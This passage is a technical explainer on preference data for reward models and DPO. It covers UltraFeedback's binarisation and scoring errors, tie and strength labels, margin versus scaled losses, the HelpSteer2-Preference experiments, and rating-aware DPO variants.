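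A threshold turns ratings into approvals. A shared cut-off of 4 fails in the earlier example because the lenient rater approves everything. If each rater's cut-off is their own average (2.75 for the strict rater and 4.75 for the lenient one), both approve the three answers of quality 4 or 5 and reject the fourth. As with standardisation, this works only because they rated the same answers. If the strict rater sees only Q and the lenient rater sees only P, their cut-offs become 3.5 and 4.5. The strict rater then rejects Q's worse answer and the lenient rater approves P's better one, although both answers have a quality of 4. Splitting pairs into approvals and disapprovals, as in the KTO experiments, also mislabels Q's worse answer.

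A developer gets scores from pairs by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. With many comparisons of each pair, this can recover the gaps between answers to the same prompt but not the offsets between prompts. If the developer sets each prompt's average to zero, P's answers get +1 and −1 and Q's get +0.5 and −0.5, so Q's worse answer scores 1.5 points below P's better answer even though the two are equally good.

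A single comparison of each pair doesn't determine the gap either. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows in the winner's favour, so the developer has to add a penalty on large rewards. If the better answer wins on both prompts, the penalised fit gives P and Q the same gap.

### UltraFeedback and its binarised version

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset of ratings that many developers now convert into comparison pairs. It has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 scored every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving about a million scores in total. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 grading criteria and had it write a critique before scoring. Each answer also has an overall score out of 10.

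The binarised version keeps one pair per prompt. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the preferred answer is the one with the highest average over the four qualities, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. Four answers could provide six pairs, so this discards most of them. The score gap also varies from pair to pair, but ordinary DPO treats all pairs alike. If the averages are 4.5, 4.4, 3 and 1.5, there is a one-in-three chance that the rejected answer is only 0.1 points worse than the preferred one.

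Averaging also sets the trade-off between qualities. An answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 for each of the other three qualities averages 4.25, so it beats an answer that scores 4 on all four.

*Helpful or Safe?* tested which trade-offs the binarised labels reflect by rescoring 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a safety reward model agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. One of the general models, ArmoRM, was trained partly on UltraFeedback's own ratings, so its agreement is unsurprising. The safety result suggests that the labels sometimes favour the less safe answer, though safety scores mean little on prompts where safety isn't at issue.

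Some of the overall scores were also wrong. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the preferred answers by score and found many that had a 10 but a scathing critique. On GitHub, dvsrepo (2023) explained in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that some of the lowest scores, 1 or less, had become high ones such as 10. A colleague then estimated how positive each critique was. Across most of the dataset, higher scores went with more positive critiques (a correlation of 0.35), but among the 9,964 answers in the highest-scoring group the correlation was −0.60. These figures are rough because the tool for judging critiques made mistakes.

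Argilla found about 2,000 cases, or 3% of prompts, in which one of the worst answers was wrongly scored 10. Binarisation makes this kind of error worse. A regression reward model would learn from one wrong score and three ordinary ones, but binarisation treats the highest-scored of the four answers as the preferred one, and that is almost always the answer with the false 10.

The company worked around the fault by ignoring the overall score and averaging the ratings of the separate qualities. In documentation for Notus, a model trained on the resulting pairs, dvilasuero says that this changed the preferred answer for about half the prompts. The fault can explain only a small part of that, so most of the changes must come from ordinary differences between GPT-4's overall scores and its average ratings. The choice of score therefore matters much more than the fault did. Notus beat Zephyr, a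 similar model trained on the original pairs, on the AlpacaEval benchmark, but Argilla left open whether repaired overall scores would have worked even better.

### Keeping ties and slight preferences

Developers don't have to drop ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replace the yes-or-no label in the Bradley–Terry loss with a number $z$ between 0 and 1:

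$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's predicted reward minus the second's. A clear preference for the first answer has a $z$ of 1, and a tie has a $z$ of 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together. If "slightly better" has a $z$ of 0.75, the loss is smallest when the first answer leads by 1.1.

The method assumes that $z$ equals, on average, the share of people who prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels make a reward model less prone to fit noise.

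They tested the method by training small reward models on labels of increasing detail. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| With ties and slight preferences | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought most of the gain. But a larger reward model supplied all the labels, in a way that guaranteed the assumption would hold. Human raters can't easily estimate what 75% of people think, and they may use "slightly better" to mean something else, such as a small difference that everyone can see.

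In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and made 25%, 50% or 75% of them ties. RewardBench accuracy stayed within 2 points of its level without ties, and fell to about chance only when every pair was a tie. Ties therefore seem about as useful as other pairs, which is a good reason to keep them rather than train on less data.

### Collecting more than one kind of information

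Raters can also provide the missing information directly, for example by saying how much better the preferred answer is. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for either answer, with no option to call a tie. They were told to use "slightly better" only for minor differences in clarity or formatting, or matters of taste, and "much better" when only one answer was correct.

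In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used a later dataset, HelpSteer3, to test whether such labels are informative. They checked whether a held-out annotator agreed with the others on pairs where the others all favoured the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong.

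The 100% may be an artefact of filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference removed pairs whose labels differed by more than 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter, its data could not include anyone who disagreed with a moderate or strong preference.

Another option is to have people score several answers shown together, as PRISM did with its sliders. RankME, a 2018 method for evaluating generated text, uses a continuous scale and a reference output. The scores show the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order, and a rater's severity only shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount.

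A developer could also collect ratings first and ask for comparisons only when the ratings are close, because comparisons are most informative when the answers are close. In HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of those. These figures suggest that comparing only the tied pairs would take about a quarter as many comparisons as comparing every pair, and would reveal a preference the ratings had missed in about 12% of all pairs.

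### Margin and scaled losses

Reward models can use strength labels in two main ways. Let $\Delta$ now be the preferred answer's predicted lead, and $m$ the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the lead in 2023, while HelpSteer2-Preference introduced a loss that multiplies by the strength instead:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

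The table compares them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss for a slight and a strong preference.

| Predicted lead | Plain | Margin, slight | Margin, strong | Scaled, slight | Scaled, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 1.31 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 3.05 | 9.15 |

The margin loss requires a larger lead for a stronger preference. When the model already scores the better answer in a strong pair 3 points higher, the margin loss still pushes the rewards apart at half its maximum force, while the scaled loss pushes less than a third as hard. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a strong pair three times in the data, so it gives more weight to ordering that pair correctly without specifying a gap.

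The scaled loss penalizes serious mistakes more heavily than the margin loss. When the model scores the preferred response in a "much better" pair 3 points below the other, the scaled loss has a gradient nearly three times as large. A wrong "much better" label would therefore do more damage under the scaled loss, but such labels are probably rarer than wrong "slightly better" ones.

HelpSteer2-Preference raises the concern that the margin loss, which is 2.13 when a strongly preferred answer leads by 1, could push a model away from a correct prediction. That seems mistaken for the pair itself, because the margin loss always falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. A more plausible problem is that widening some gaps to match the margins uses capacity the model needs to order other pairs.

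### A matched test of ratings and comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides an unusually fair test of regression against Bradley–Terry training, because the same annotators rated and compared the same answers. The researchers filtered and averaged the preferences much as they had the HelpSteer2 ratings, and also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because it removed disagreement.

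The preferences closely matched the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. In 93% of strong preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. The annotators rated both answers just before comparing them, which probably made the ratings and preferences more consistent.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. They trained each Bradley–Terry version twice, starting once from the language model and once from the regression model that predicts helpfulness.

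| Training | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss and regression on helpfulness did about equally well on their own. The best result came from regression followed by the scaled loss, and extrapolating the change in weights beyond the end of this training raised the score to 94.1. Training the regression model further with the plain or margin loss did not improve it.

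These differences are small, and gaps of less than a point could be due to chance. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. A separate analysis found slight overlap between the training and test prompts. Removing the overlapping prompts lowered the 93.7 score to 93.3.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other. The researchers repeated the two-stage training but made the pairs by sorting the HelpSteer2 ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model alone, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Unlike sorted ratings, direct comparisons add information that wasn't in the regression model's training data.

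The order of training matters too. Regression after Bradley–Terry training scored only 92.2, probably because the rewards had spread from about −35 to 5 and regression had to bring them back to between 0 and 4. The wide spread is also a drawback of the best model, whose rewards on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. The researchers therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed score, and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

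Conversion did more damage when the researchers trained a policy directly with DPO.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Sorted ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The sets don't contain exactly the same pairs, because one omits tied ratings and the other omits preferences that averaged zero. Even so, the gap is large for two sets of labels from the same people. Using preference strength made little difference here. Plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored between 40.4 and 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard.

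### Adding rating gaps to DPO

More recent work has tried to get more out of strength information in DPO. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two main methods for pairs that also have ratings. Let $d$ be the preferred answer's lead in implied reward, $\beta$ times the difference in $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and let $g$ be its lead in the ratings. The losses are

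$$\text{RDPO: } -\log\sigma\!\Big(d-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g\Big), \qquad \text{ML-RDPO: } -\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(g-d)^2}{2V}.$$

RDPO is a margin loss whose margin depends on the rating gap. A developer who trusts the ratings sets the constant $\beta_1$ to a small value. With $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ both at 0.1, as in the main experiments, the margin equals the rating gap, so it would be 2 for the strict rater's scores for P.

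The ML-RDPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus a squared error like the one used for willingness-to-pay labels. Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The two terms are separate, so the method can use pairs with no ratings. In one test it still beat DPO when half the ratings were missing.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed when rewards vary widely. This fits the earlier calculation that a comparison gives little information about the size of a large gap. They also prove that RDPO can do at least about as well as DPO however bad the ratings are, but only if the developer sets $\beta_1$ to match the ratings' accuracy. When they swapped the two answers' scores in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely fell with $\beta_1$ at 1/10 but fell quickly at 1/40.

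In the main tests, the researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on binarised UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks. RDPO ranked first in three of the six model-benchmark combinations and second or third in the others. These results provide little evidence about combining two kinds of human judgement, because the pairs in this dataset were made by sorting ratings, so RDPO was restoring information that binarisation had removed.

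The success of ML-RDPO is also hard to interpret. With $V$ at its chosen value of 0.01, a pair with a rating gap of 2 and an implied lead of 1 has a squared-error term of 50 and a DPO term of 0.31, so the method is almost pure regression on rating gaps. It did better than an existing method that uses only that regression, but the researchers trained that method with a tenth of the learning rate, which may explain the difference.

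Khorasani and colleagues tested margins on HelpSteer3, whose strength labels come from people. Their full method subtracts the margin from the lead, then divides the result by a learned scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. A high scale softens the loss on prompts where earlier models' leads tended to fall short of the margins. The method also divides each answer's implied reward by the answer's length. The table shows how often each method beat plain DPO on 800 prompts, as judged by a reward model.

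| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margin and prompt scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margin and length correction | – | 56.6% |
| Margin, prompt scale and length correction | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO (length correction, no strength labels) | 51.2% | 58.9% |

Margins alone helped little, and on the larger model they did worse than SimPO, which ignores strength. The full method was clearly the best, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage depends on strength labels, because no version used both the prompt scale and the length correction without a margin. Each result also comes from a single training run.

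### When the labels conflict

When ratings and comparisons are collected separately, they sometimes favour different answers, as they often did when Bansal and colleagues had different people provide them. The loss then determines which label has more influence. Suppose a person prefers answer A, but the ratings put it 2 points below answer B. With the settings above, RDPO starts with a margin of −2, so it pushes towards A only about a quarter as hard as DPO does. ML-RDPO instead settles with A an implied 1.99 points below B, almost exactly matching the ratings.

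When ratings and a direct comparison conflict, the better choice depends on the cause. If different people rated the two answers, a difference in how harshly they rate may have reversed the order, and the direct comparison is more trustworthy. If one person gave all the labels, rating and comparing may have drawn their attention to different qualities, as Bansal and colleagues suggested.

Clear guidelines can prevent some of these conflicts. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had to compare responses on instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Under these rules, only 7.4% of pairs had different helpfulness ratings but no overall preference. The researchers attribute most of these cases to annotators whose opposing preferences cancelled out when averaged. For such pairs, the individual labels are more useful than the average because they show whether annotators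 all saw a small difference or strongly disagreed about which answer was better.
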